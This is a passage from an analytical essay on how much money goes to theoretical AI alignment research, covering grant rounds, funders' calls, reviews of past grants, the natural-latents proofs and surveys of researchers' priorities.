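The fund's list of grants gives names and amounts but no research topics, so readers have to identify the theorists by their other work. Together with Wentworth, David Lorell proved the theorem about natural latents. Sam Eisenstat and James Payor used to work at MIRI. The Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL) studies idealised agents using learning theory, and the Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE), as its name suggests, is a network for the field of agent foundations. AFFINE received two grants, one for technical research and one for algorithm design.

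The fund had recommenders on three tracks, with six on the main track and three each on the freedom and fairness tracks. The table shows how much each source recommended, in thousands of dollars.

| Recipient | Main track | Freedom track | Simulated average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eisenstat Research Program | 251 | 195 | 147 | 593 |
| John Wentworth | 108 | 120 | 30 | 258 |
| David Lorell | 80 | 110 | 40 | 230 |
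| James Payor | 105 | 34 | 63 | 202 |
| AFFINE, technical research | 43 | 97 | 25 | 165 |
| CORAL | 47 | 71 | 22 | 140 |
| AFFINE, algorithm design | 0 | 64 | 15 | 79 |
| All seven | 634 | 691 | 342 | 1,667 |
| Share of that source's recommendations | 4.2% | 4.9% | 9.6% | 4.9% |

The fairness track recommended nothing for any of them.

Six of the seven received money from both the main track and the freedom track. Since different people sat on the two tracks, each of those six probably had at least two supporters. AFFINE's algorithm design is the only one that might have depended on a single supporter. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also lets recommenders publicly disown a grant. This happened to two of the round's recipients, neither of them a theorist.

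Theory's share was about twice as large in the simulated average as in the round as a whole, which would be surprising if theory were funded only because the process favours enthusiasts. But an average can be high because one person is very keen. In the earlier example, averaging Ana's and Ben's valuations puts the theory group's first dollar at 5, even though Ben values it at 0. The simulated recommender also had only $3.58 million to allocate, so a few grants can change its percentages considerably.

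Theory's 4.9% share also depends on which grants count as theory. Five other recipients do some theory or train people who might: a fellowship called PIBBSS, the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague, Timaeus, the Topos Institute and Live Theory. Timaeus, for example, takes its ideas from an abstract theory of learning but tests them on neural networks. Counting all five in full raises the share to about 12%. MIRI got $1.6 million, nearly as much as the seven theory grants together, but it now works mainly on communication and policy, so it doesn't belong in either count.

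Experimental work did not receive much more than theory. FAR AI, Palisade Research and METR, three groups that test AI models, received $2.6 million between them. Most of the round went to policy, forecasting, journalism and other work that is neither theory nor experiment. The AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts, received $2.0 million.

The gap reverses if conditional money is excluded. The three experimental groups received about $2.1 million as matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if the group raises money elsewhere. FAR AI chose a rate of 25 cents for each outside dollar, so it has to raise about $2.9 million to collect its $719,000. The three groups could count on only $525,000 between them, compared with $1.67 million for the theorists, none of whose grants carried a matching pledge. Applicants chose whether to accept matching, and the process rewarded those who did.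 An established laboratory can take that risk, but a theorist whose other likely donors are a few people online would be unwise to.

Wentworth had already been awarded $200,000 of his $258,000 as a speculation grant, so the full process added only $58,000. Payor's speculation grant was slightly larger than his eventual recommendation, and in such cases the fund gives the larger amount. The quick early decision therefore mattered more than the curves for both of them.

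Two of the six main-track recommenders, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, lead MIRI, and half of Eisenstat's grant passes through MIRI. They know the theorists' work better than almost anyone, so it makes sense to consult them, but that familiarity is also a reason to want a second opinion.

### Open Philanthropy's call for proposals

In February 2025, Open Philanthropy invited proposals for technical AI safety research and planned to spend about $40 million in five months. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* put Open Philanthropy's 2024 grants for technical alignment and oversight at around $12 million, although the two figures may not cover quite the same kinds of work.

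The call named 21 research areas. Most concerned experiments on language models, such as finding inputs that make a model misbehave, checking whether it hides dangerous abilities, and watching its internal activity for signs of deception. A few areas were theoretical. One was using a model's internal structure to estimate how often it will do something terrible, without waiting for it to happen. Another was studying which solutions training tends to find when several would fit the data equally well. The call also covered conceptual work on how powerful AI might go wrong, and new ideas for aligning a superintelligence.

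A researcher working on natural latents could have applied under one of these headings, most easily by proposing to look for latents inside a language model. It would have been harder for someone studying ideal agents with unlimited computing power, because the call preferred work with some bearing on language models. That preference is reasonable for a funder that expects language models, or something like them, to become the dangerous systems. But theorists and experimenters disagree about whether they will, and the preference meant that theorists had to settle that question in advance.

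A funder's call for proposals describes the work it hopes to support, which may differ from the work it funds. A foundation's donors can also limit what its staff fund. Most of Open Philanthropy's money came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, and in 2024 Good Ventures withdrew from several of the smaller areas it had supported. After that, the lack of a grant in an unusual area could mean that the staff judged the work poor, or only that the donors no longer wanted to be involved.

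### Mathematics in the Alignment Project

The British government's AI Security Institute and its partners funded more mathematics than anyone else discussed here, but little of it seems to resemble agent foundations. Their Alignment Project drew applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, and at most 7.5% of the applications succeeded. The Long-Term Future Fund accepted 54% of applications in late 2021, not counting those it rejected at a glance.

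The institute picked out three of the 60 winning projects to illustrate the range.

- Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, economists at Yale and MIT, are applying the mathematics of incentives and information to AI. One of their questions is what an AI system should remember about its users and what it should deliberately forget.
- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are studying a training method whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, which could make it easier to predict the model that comes out. They will test it at a meaningful scale.
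- LawZero, a nonprofit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them.

The first is clearly theoretical, the second starts as theory and ends in experiments, and the third is mostly engineering. CIFAR (2026), a Canadian research organisation that helps to fund the project, describes a further award to the statistician Linglong Kong. He wants to establish whether corrective training can reliably fix a model that has started to misbehave after release, or whether developers will need a more fundamental remedy.

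Kong's results will be easier to check than work in agent foundations, though they may be as hard to follow as a paper on natural latents. They will be about a procedure that companies already use, and many statisticians can judge whether the proofs hold and the assumptions are reasonable. Wentworth is trying to find out what a concept is, and there is no comparable group of specialists in abstraction to check his answer.

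The scheme did not exclude that kind of work. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* encourages projects beyond its list as long as they address either how to stop AI systems from taking dangerous actions or how to design systems that don't attempt them. When it launched the scheme, UK AISI said it had deliberately chosen areas it thinks the AI safety community underrates. So the institute was also looking for neglected research, and found it in complexity theory and economics. Researchers in those subjects can work on alignment without giving up their existing jobs, students or journals.

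The opening may not last. UK AISI had planned a second round for the summer of 2026, but *The Alignment Project* now says a similar programme is unlikely this year, though other academic grants should follow.

### Theory's share of money and people

Nobody can give an exact total for AI safety funding, because companies don't publish what they spend on it and grants announced in the same year may cover anything from six months to three years. The three programmes described here add up to about $105 million, which can serve as a rough denominator. Open Philanthropy planned to spend $40 million, the Alignment Project came to about $36 million at recent exchange rates, and around $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's round went to AI.

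The seven theory grants make up 1.6% of this total. If agent foundations received nothing from the other two programmes, its share is 1.6%, and each additional million dollars would add about one percentage point. Including company spending would lower the share, since almost all of that money goes to experiments.

Theory's share of the money is much larger if academic mathematics counts as theory. If a third of the Alignment Project's money went to mathematical work, for example, theory's share would be about 13%. Four average awards from the Alignment Project are worth more than the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave to all seven theory projects combined. People who say that theory is underfunded and people who say that governments now fund plenty of it can both be right, because they are talking about different research.

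Theory in the narrow sense is also a small part of the field by headcount, though less so than by funding. Stephen McAleese estimated in 2025 that about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety. If three dozen of them are theorists in the narrow sense, they make up 6% of the people and receive perhaps 2% of the money. I'd expect some gap, because theorists don't need much computing power or many engineers. Some empirical areas are small too. Only about 5 to 20 people study the odd behaviour of language models, such as producing nonsense in response to certain strings of text.

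The records seem incomplete. At $200,000 each, three dozen theorists would cost $7.2 million a year, and the seven grants from 2025 would pay for about eight of them. The other 28 must be supported by grants that don't appear in these records, by university posts or by savings, or they must cost much less than $200,000 each.

Adding up the funders' totals would also count some money twice. The Long-Term Future Fund received $675,000 from Tallinn through the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2021, so when it paid a theorist that year, some of the money may have been Tallinn's. Asya Bergal chaired the Long-Term Future Fund while working for Open Philanthropy. A theorist who applies to several funders therefore gets fewer independent opinions than the number of funders suggests, and a second refusal may add little information.

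The Survival and Flourishing Fund planned a main track of $10–20 million for 2026, up from the $6–12 million planned for 2025. These plans are a poor guide to what the fund will actually grant, since the whole 2025 round was planned at $20 million at most and came to $34 million. If theory kept its 4.9% share of a $20 million track, it would get about $1 million, enough to pay five theorists for a year.

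### Neglect, few applicants or judgement

Funders may have neglected theory, but the 1.6% figure would also result if hardly any theorists applied, or if funders looked carefully at the theorists' proposals and preferred others.

There is some evidence that applicants are scarce. The manager who wrote up Wentworth's 2021 grant did not think AI safety was very short of money, and expected that good opportunities would usually get funded. MATS has since found a shortage of senior researchers across the field. If applicants are scarce, theory gets little money because there are few theorists to fund. But the manager was writing before Bankman-Fried's fortune vanished and before Good Ventures narrowed its giving, and uncertain funding will also reduce the number of people in a field. Abram Demski had years of experience at MIRI when he turned to small monthly donations in 2024. He had only just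 begun to look for grants, so his case doesn't prove much, but it would be surprising if the field had more money than theorists.

Judgement clearly plays a part too. Open Philanthropy's doubts about agent foundations in 2016 came from a serious review, and its preference for language models in 2025 is consistent with those doubts. Gleave's high bar for independent researchers was also a considered view, though it was about how people work rather than about theory. But no funder seems to have examined the theoretical agendas in comparable depth since 2016. A funding call that omits agent foundations will receive few proposals for it. The omission is a judgement about a whole approach, and it may well be correct, but it can go unexamined for years because the funder has so few proposals to assess.

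The 2025 round comes closest to a direct comparison, because recommenders weighed theorists against laboratories, policy groups and all other applicants. They gave theory 4.9%, and their simulated average was 9.6%, both well above 1.6%. The recommenders were not a random sample, since they included two of MIRI's leaders, but MIRI's leaders had by then given up on running such research themselves. Tallinn may also give more to theory because the larger funders give so little, in which case his share reflects their choices as much as the theorists' merits.

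How much this matters depends on how good theory is. In the earlier square-root example, where experiments do three times as much good as theory for the same money, the best share for theory was 10% of funding. A field that gives theory 1.6% loses only about 2% of the good it could have done. But the next dollar would do 2.6 times as much good in theory as in experiments, so an individual donor who accepts those assumptions should give it to a theorist. If academic mathematics is a good substitute for agent foundations, theory already gets more than its best share, and the donor should fund experiments instead.

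Funders could settle part of the argument by publishing how many theory proposals they receive and how much money theorists request. A 5% share of funding would match demand if theorists made 5% of the requests, but fall well short of it if they made 25%. The Survival and Flourishing Fund names its recipients but not the applicants it turned down, and the Long-Term Future Fund's acceptance rate combines theory with other work.

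A donor who doesn't want to wait could run the test directly by offering $1 million, about the cost of two Alignment Project awards, in an open call for agent foundations and abstraction research. If the call attracted four serious proposals, the shortage is of people, and the donor should fund supervision and training. If it attracted forty, either the existing funders have been leaving good candidates unfunded, or they have already seen most of them and can explain why they declined.

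## What earlier theory grants produced and how researchers judge the balance

A donor who ran such a call would have to decide some years later whether the grants had worked. A theory grant might count as a success if the grantee proves a theorem, somebody uses the theory on a real AI model, a developer changes what it does as a result, or the grant trains a person who later does good work elsewhere. Logical induction, MIRI's method for giving probabilities to mathematical statements, succeeds by the first standard, but Open Philanthropy's advisers doubted that such work would ever change how anyone builds AI.

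The measured success rate can vary more than tenfold depending on what counts as success. If a donor made 1,000 grants like the earlier $200,000 example and every estimate were right, about 60 would produce a sound and usable theory, 18 a method that works on real models, and five a change in what developers do. One evaluator could honestly report a success rate of 6% by counting usable theories, and another 0.5% by counting changes in what developers do. Counting every proved theorem would give a much higher rate, because a competent mathematician can nearly always prove something. Training is not a step in this chain, since a grant can train somebody well even if its theory fails.

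### A review of 23 grants

Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, examined what had become of grants from the fund's November 2018 and April 2019 rounds, made soon after it changed managers and turned from established organisations to more speculative projects. Every grantee had had at least two years to produce something. Sempere searched for each one on Google and two online forums, mostly without contacting anyone, and aimed for 80% of the value of a full evaluation in 20% of the time.

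| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Sempere put the success rate at 30 to 40%, which is lower than his table implies. Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48%, did at least as well as expected, and they received 41% of the money. The rate rises to 65% if the six grants he could find little about are left out. Only 26% of all 23 grants beat expectations.

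Sempere found the rate a little disappointing, but thought it might mean that the fund was taking the right amount of risk for hits-based giving. The ratings can't really support that conclusion. Robert Miles received $39,000 to make videos about alignment, and his average views rose from about 20,000 to 107,000. Sempere rated this more successful than expected, but noted that what matters is whether the videos produce researchers or donors, which he couldn't tell. A community centre in Moscow received $50,000, stayed open and became financially independent, and he rated it as successful as expected. Both ratings seem fair, but neither project is a hit in Karnofsky's sense. "Expected" is also ambiguous for a long shot, because a theory project that achieves nothing has done what its funder thought most likely.

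The grants about which Sempere had very little information received more money than any other group. He at first took the lack of information as a sign of failure, but when he followed up on some of these grantees, he found that several had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. A theorist who spends a year discarding definitions could easily end up in this group. Sempere also left out five grants, worth $195,000, because of a perceived conflict of interest, and published only two individual ratings because he didn't want to embarrass people who had taken reasonable risks. Outsiders therefore can't work out how the theorists did compared with other grantees.

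His most useful finding for a theory funder is that grantees who had already done the kind of work they proposed seemed to succeed significantly more often. Choosing grantees on this basis favours people who begin unpaid and apply once they have something to show, though it excludes anyone who can't afford to do that.

### What the abstraction programme has proved

Wentworth's research on abstraction is easier to judge than most grant-funded theory, because he and Lorell have published their failures as well as their results. Many of the early results were informal. When Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner reviewed the programme in *Natural Abstractions*, they wrote formal proofs for several of them.

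One result was the telephone theorem, named after the children's game of passing a message along a line. It shows that information passing through a long chain of variables is eventually either lost or passed on perfectly from each step to the next. Another result generalised a classic theorem in statistics about when a short summary can hold everything relevant in a large set of data. Wentworth had assumed that the information surviving in the telephone theorem would usually fit into such a summary, but later accepted that this may not be true in general. This was a serious gap, because a concept is only useful if it is much simpler than the thing it describes.

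Natural latents came later and addressed a different problem. Wentworth and Lorell wrote that the framework handled approximation well, which they called "a major piece missing previously". In their example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. Both batches nearly always give the same answer. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, the answer for the first batch carries about one bit of information, and someone who has seen only the second batch is missing about 0.06 of a bit on average. The theorem then guarantees that any hidden variable that fully explains how the two batches are related, such as the bias, nearly determines the answer.

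The coin example is useful because it shows that the guarantee survives small errors, which real data always contain. Its conclusion, that a coin's bias indicates which side will come up more often, was already obvious. A neural network would be much harder, because Wentworth and Lorell assume that both agents already agree on how to divide what they observe into parts. With a coin the two batches are obvious, but a researcher studying a network has to choose the parts and may choose badly.

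### A proof that failed and came back

The problem that held the programme up longest in 2025 concerned a looser kind of natural latent. Under the strict definition, either part of a system reveals the latent's value. Under the looser, "stochastic" definition, someone who has seen one part learns nothing more about the latent from the other, but may still be unsure of its value. Suppose a mirror fogs up and a person gets goose pimples below roughly the same temperature. Either one shows whether the room is colder than that, but not the exact temperature. The temperature is a natural latent only in the looser sense, while whether the room is colder than the threshold is a natural latent in the strict sense.

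Wentworth and Lorell wanted to prove that whenever a looser latent exists, a strict one exists too, with errors at most a fixed multiple as large. They offered a $500 bounty in April 2025, spent most of four months on the problem themselves, and announced a proof that August in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. They expected nearly all their later work on natural latents to build on it. One reader, who had started to worry that the programme was only strengthening its foundations, welcomed the result as evidence that deeper progress was possible. Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood then found an invalid step in the proof, which Wentworth and Lorell couldn't repair.

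Wentworth and Lorell had called their previous paper "mediocre", mainly because it used the looser latents, which give a weaker and messier guarantee. The new proof was supposed to let them switch to strict latents without leaving out any interesting cases. When it failed, the theorem about translating between Alice's and Bob's concepts still held because it did not depend on the proof, but they no longer knew how many cases it covered.

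In August 2026 Lorell published a different proof. He had spent about a month getting AI models to write it in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The proof shows that the strict latent's total error is at most 1,771 times the looser one's. If the looser latent's errors add up to 0.01 bits, this bound is almost 18 bits, which is useless for a variable that carries only a few bits. Other people, also using AI, have since reduced the multiple to below 7, which lowers the bound in this example to 0.07 bits, and have shown that the multiple can't be as low as 2.

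This is a definite success by the first standard, but it is less clear how much anyone has learned from it. Lorell thought his machine-written proof too ugly to set out in ordinary prose and still wanted a simpler one that people could understand. One of the people who improved on his result doubted that it mattered much to the programme as a whole. An evaluator would also have judged the work a success in August 2025, a failure in early 2026, and a success again in August 2026.

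### Beyond the theorems

The programme had produced little by 2025 that met the second standard, use on real models. Wentworth and Lorell's evidence that networks share concepts comes from other people's experiments, such as successful attempts to graft parts of one network onto another. Those results make the hypothesis more plausible, but they don't show that natural latents can find a concept inside a network that existing methods would miss. Developers come last in Wentworth's plan, so it is too early to judge the programme by the third standard.

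The programme looks better if a funder counts the people who have worked on its ideas. Gillen and Harwood understood the proof well enough to show that it failed, and many theories get less scrutiny than that. Shallow Review's *Natural Abstractions* entry also lists *Condensation*, in which Sam Eisenstat asks a similar question about when different agents will use the same concepts. Another paper it lists, *Factored space models*, is about levels of abstraction and was written by Lang, Eisenstat, Scott Garrabrant and others. Lang, one of the programme's main critics, has now worked in the area himself. But Eisenstat and Garrabrant were already established theorists, so a funder can't credit Wentworth's grants with training them.

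### An agenda that moved to experiments

Singular learning theory is the comparison that supporters of theory might prefer. The Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed it to explain statistical models, including neural networks, in which many different settings produce the same behaviour. Ordinary statistical theory handles these models badly. In Watanabe's theory, the cost of a region of possible settings, after a model has seen n examples, is roughly

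nL + λ ln n

where L is the average error in that region and λ measures how complex the region is. The lowest cost wins. A region where many settings behave almost identically has a small λ, so it can win at first even if its error is a little higher. The first term grows faster than the second, so with more data the advantage passes to regions with lower error, and the preferred solution can change abruptly. Researchers at Timaeus and elsewhere estimate quantities like λ in trained networks and look for such changes during training.

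Wentworth hopes to follow this path from a definition to a measurement on a real network. The example gives only modest support to funding theory early, though, because Watanabe was a university professor and much of his theory was in place before anyone applied it to alignment. Safety donors have mainly paid for the later step of applying an existing theory to neural networks, which is cheaper and easier to judge than building one. A donor who finds the example persuasive should look first for other finished theories that nobody has tried on a network. Agent foundations has fewer such theories to draw on, which is partly why its supporters want to fund new ones.

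Moving to experiments also doesn't settle whether an agenda is worth the money. In 2026 CaML, a research group that polls people on alignment controversies, was still asking whether work on how language models learn, such as singular learning theory, is underrated compared with work on instilling specific behaviours.

### What researchers think of the mix

AE Studio, a company that works on neglected approaches to alignment, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers in 2024. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that respondents generally disagreed that current research was on track to solve alignment before artificial general intelligence arrives, and doubted that existing agendas covered the plausible approaches well. AE Studio now says that fewer than one in ten researchers think today's methods will be enough.

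The same respondents ranked theory last. They were most excited about evaluations and interpretability, then about ways of controlling or modifying current models, then about getting AI to solve alignment. Theory included provably safe designs and corrigibility, which means building an AI that lets people correct it. Most respondents did not expect artificial general intelligence within five years, so very short timelines don't explain the low ranking.

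These answers are compatible, since someone can think the field is missing something without thinking it is missing theorems. Respondents named cognitive psychology, behavioural science and research on AI that works like a brain as neglected areas. AE Studio suspects that researchers prefer evaluations and interpretability because progress there is tangible and prestigious, much as Wentworth argues. AE Studio has an interest in that conclusion, because it says its own neglected approaches would probably be classed as theory, the unpopular category.

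AE Studio recruited almost all its survey respondents by posting on two forums, and gave $40 to charity for each eligible response. One commenter had abandoned the survey as too long and expected that the people who finished it would be more junior and less busy. AE Studio replied that it took about 15 minutes, that roughly 80% of respondents had funding for their work, and that about 75% had done that work for more than a year. This suggests that most respondents were not amateurs, but many may still have been junior, since most were under 30 and only about 40% had been involved for two years or more. The organisations respondents named included OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, but not MIRI or Google DeepMind. However, MATS commented that its own applicants and mentors had similar priorities, with agent foundations and other theory at the bottom, so the survey's ranking probably doesn't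 just reflect who answered.

*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on interviews with 17 safety researchers, found that they were most excited about interpretability, evaluations and governance. But one of the main ways they thought AI safety might prevent a disaster was by helping to build a fundamental science of AI, which some theorists would say they are already doing.

In a newer survey, *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked about theoretical topics individually. They invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of technical safety research, and 53 rated at least one. Respondents chose the categories they knew. For each area, they rated their agreement with two statements on a scale of 1 to 5. The first was that solving the area's problems would greatly reduce the risk of severe harm, and the second was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant,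 measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues ranked the 76 areas with enough answers by multiplying the two average ratings.

| Area | Rank | Importance | Tractability | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring AI agents | 4 | 4.67 | 4.22 | 9 |
| Developmental interpretability | 50 | 3.75 | 3.29 | 7–8 |
| Decision theory and rational agency | 53 | 3.70 | 3.20 | 10 |
| Embedded agency | 59 | 3.55 | 3.09 | 11 |
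| Feature and circuit analysis | 60 | 3.43 | 3.17 | 6–7 |
| Optimisation and loss landscapes | 76 | 2.00 | 2.33 | 3 |

Embedded agency, the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about, is a central topic in agent foundations. Developmental interpretability, which applies singular learning theory to networks during training, scored slightly higher than embedded agency in the survey. But if individual ratings typically differ from the average by a point, an average of ten ratings has a margin of error of about 0.3 either way, so the difference could be due to chance. The same is true of the differences between these two and feature and circuit analysis, an experimental method of taking networks apart. The gap between embedded agency and monitoring AI agents is much harder to explain by chance.

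The tractability question suited theory poorly. Its $10 million would pay 25 theorists $200,000 a year for two years, and 25 is more than twice the highest estimate of how many people work full time on natural abstractions. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that a two-year horizon counts against long-term research. But the importance question had no such deadline, and people who considered themselves qualified to judge embedded agency still rated its importance at only 3.55, about halfway between "neutral" and "agree".

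We can't tell from a low ranking how much money theory should get. Someone could rank it last and still think the 1.6% of funding in the earlier estimate is too little.

### Too little money, or enough time

Supporters can argue from this history that long-shot theory has never been properly tested. Wentworth's known grants average about $100,000 a year, and funders got a precise definition, a theorem about translating concepts, and a conjecture that turned out to be true. MIRI had far more money but spent much of it on other research. Singular learning theory had years of university work behind it before safety researchers began testing it on neural networks. On this reading, a few people working for a few years could hardly have got further.

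Sceptics can answer that the field has had long enough to produce something useful. MIRI worked on agent foundations for more than a decade before its leaders gave up on getting results in time. Chan, Lang and Jenner questioned the abstraction programme's progress in 2023, and two years later its founder still regarded the link to real networks as an open question. Some people have also become less worried about alignment, and if they are right, theory that is slow to develop could succeed and still make little difference. Transformer reports that Garriga-Alonso left his safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. David Dalrymple, a programme director at ARIA, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment.

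Much of the disagreement is about how much a sound theory should have produced by now. Suppose a donor initially gave a 30% chance that the abstraction programme was sound. If a sound programme of this size had only a 20% chance of yielding a working method by now, the lack of one lowers the donor's estimate to about 26%. If it had a 70% chance, the estimate falls to 11%. Because so few people are involved, the 20% figure seems closer to the truth, so the lack of a method justifies some doubt but not closing the programme.

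It doesn't follow that more money would have helped. The conjecture that stopped Wentworth and Lorell in 2025 was proved after a month of work with AI models that didn't exist when they started, and a grant twice as large might not have brought the proof any sooner. The programme now lacks a test on a network. Wentworth and Lorell wrote in 2025 that the looser latents are relatively easy to look for in data, by searching for three variables each of which explains how the other two are related, and that the next step is to work out the strict latent the three share. If somebody did this in a small trained network and found a concept that existing methods had missed, the case for more funding would be much stronger. If nobody has managed it after another two years of cheap AI help, it will be hard to attribute the failure to a lack of funding.
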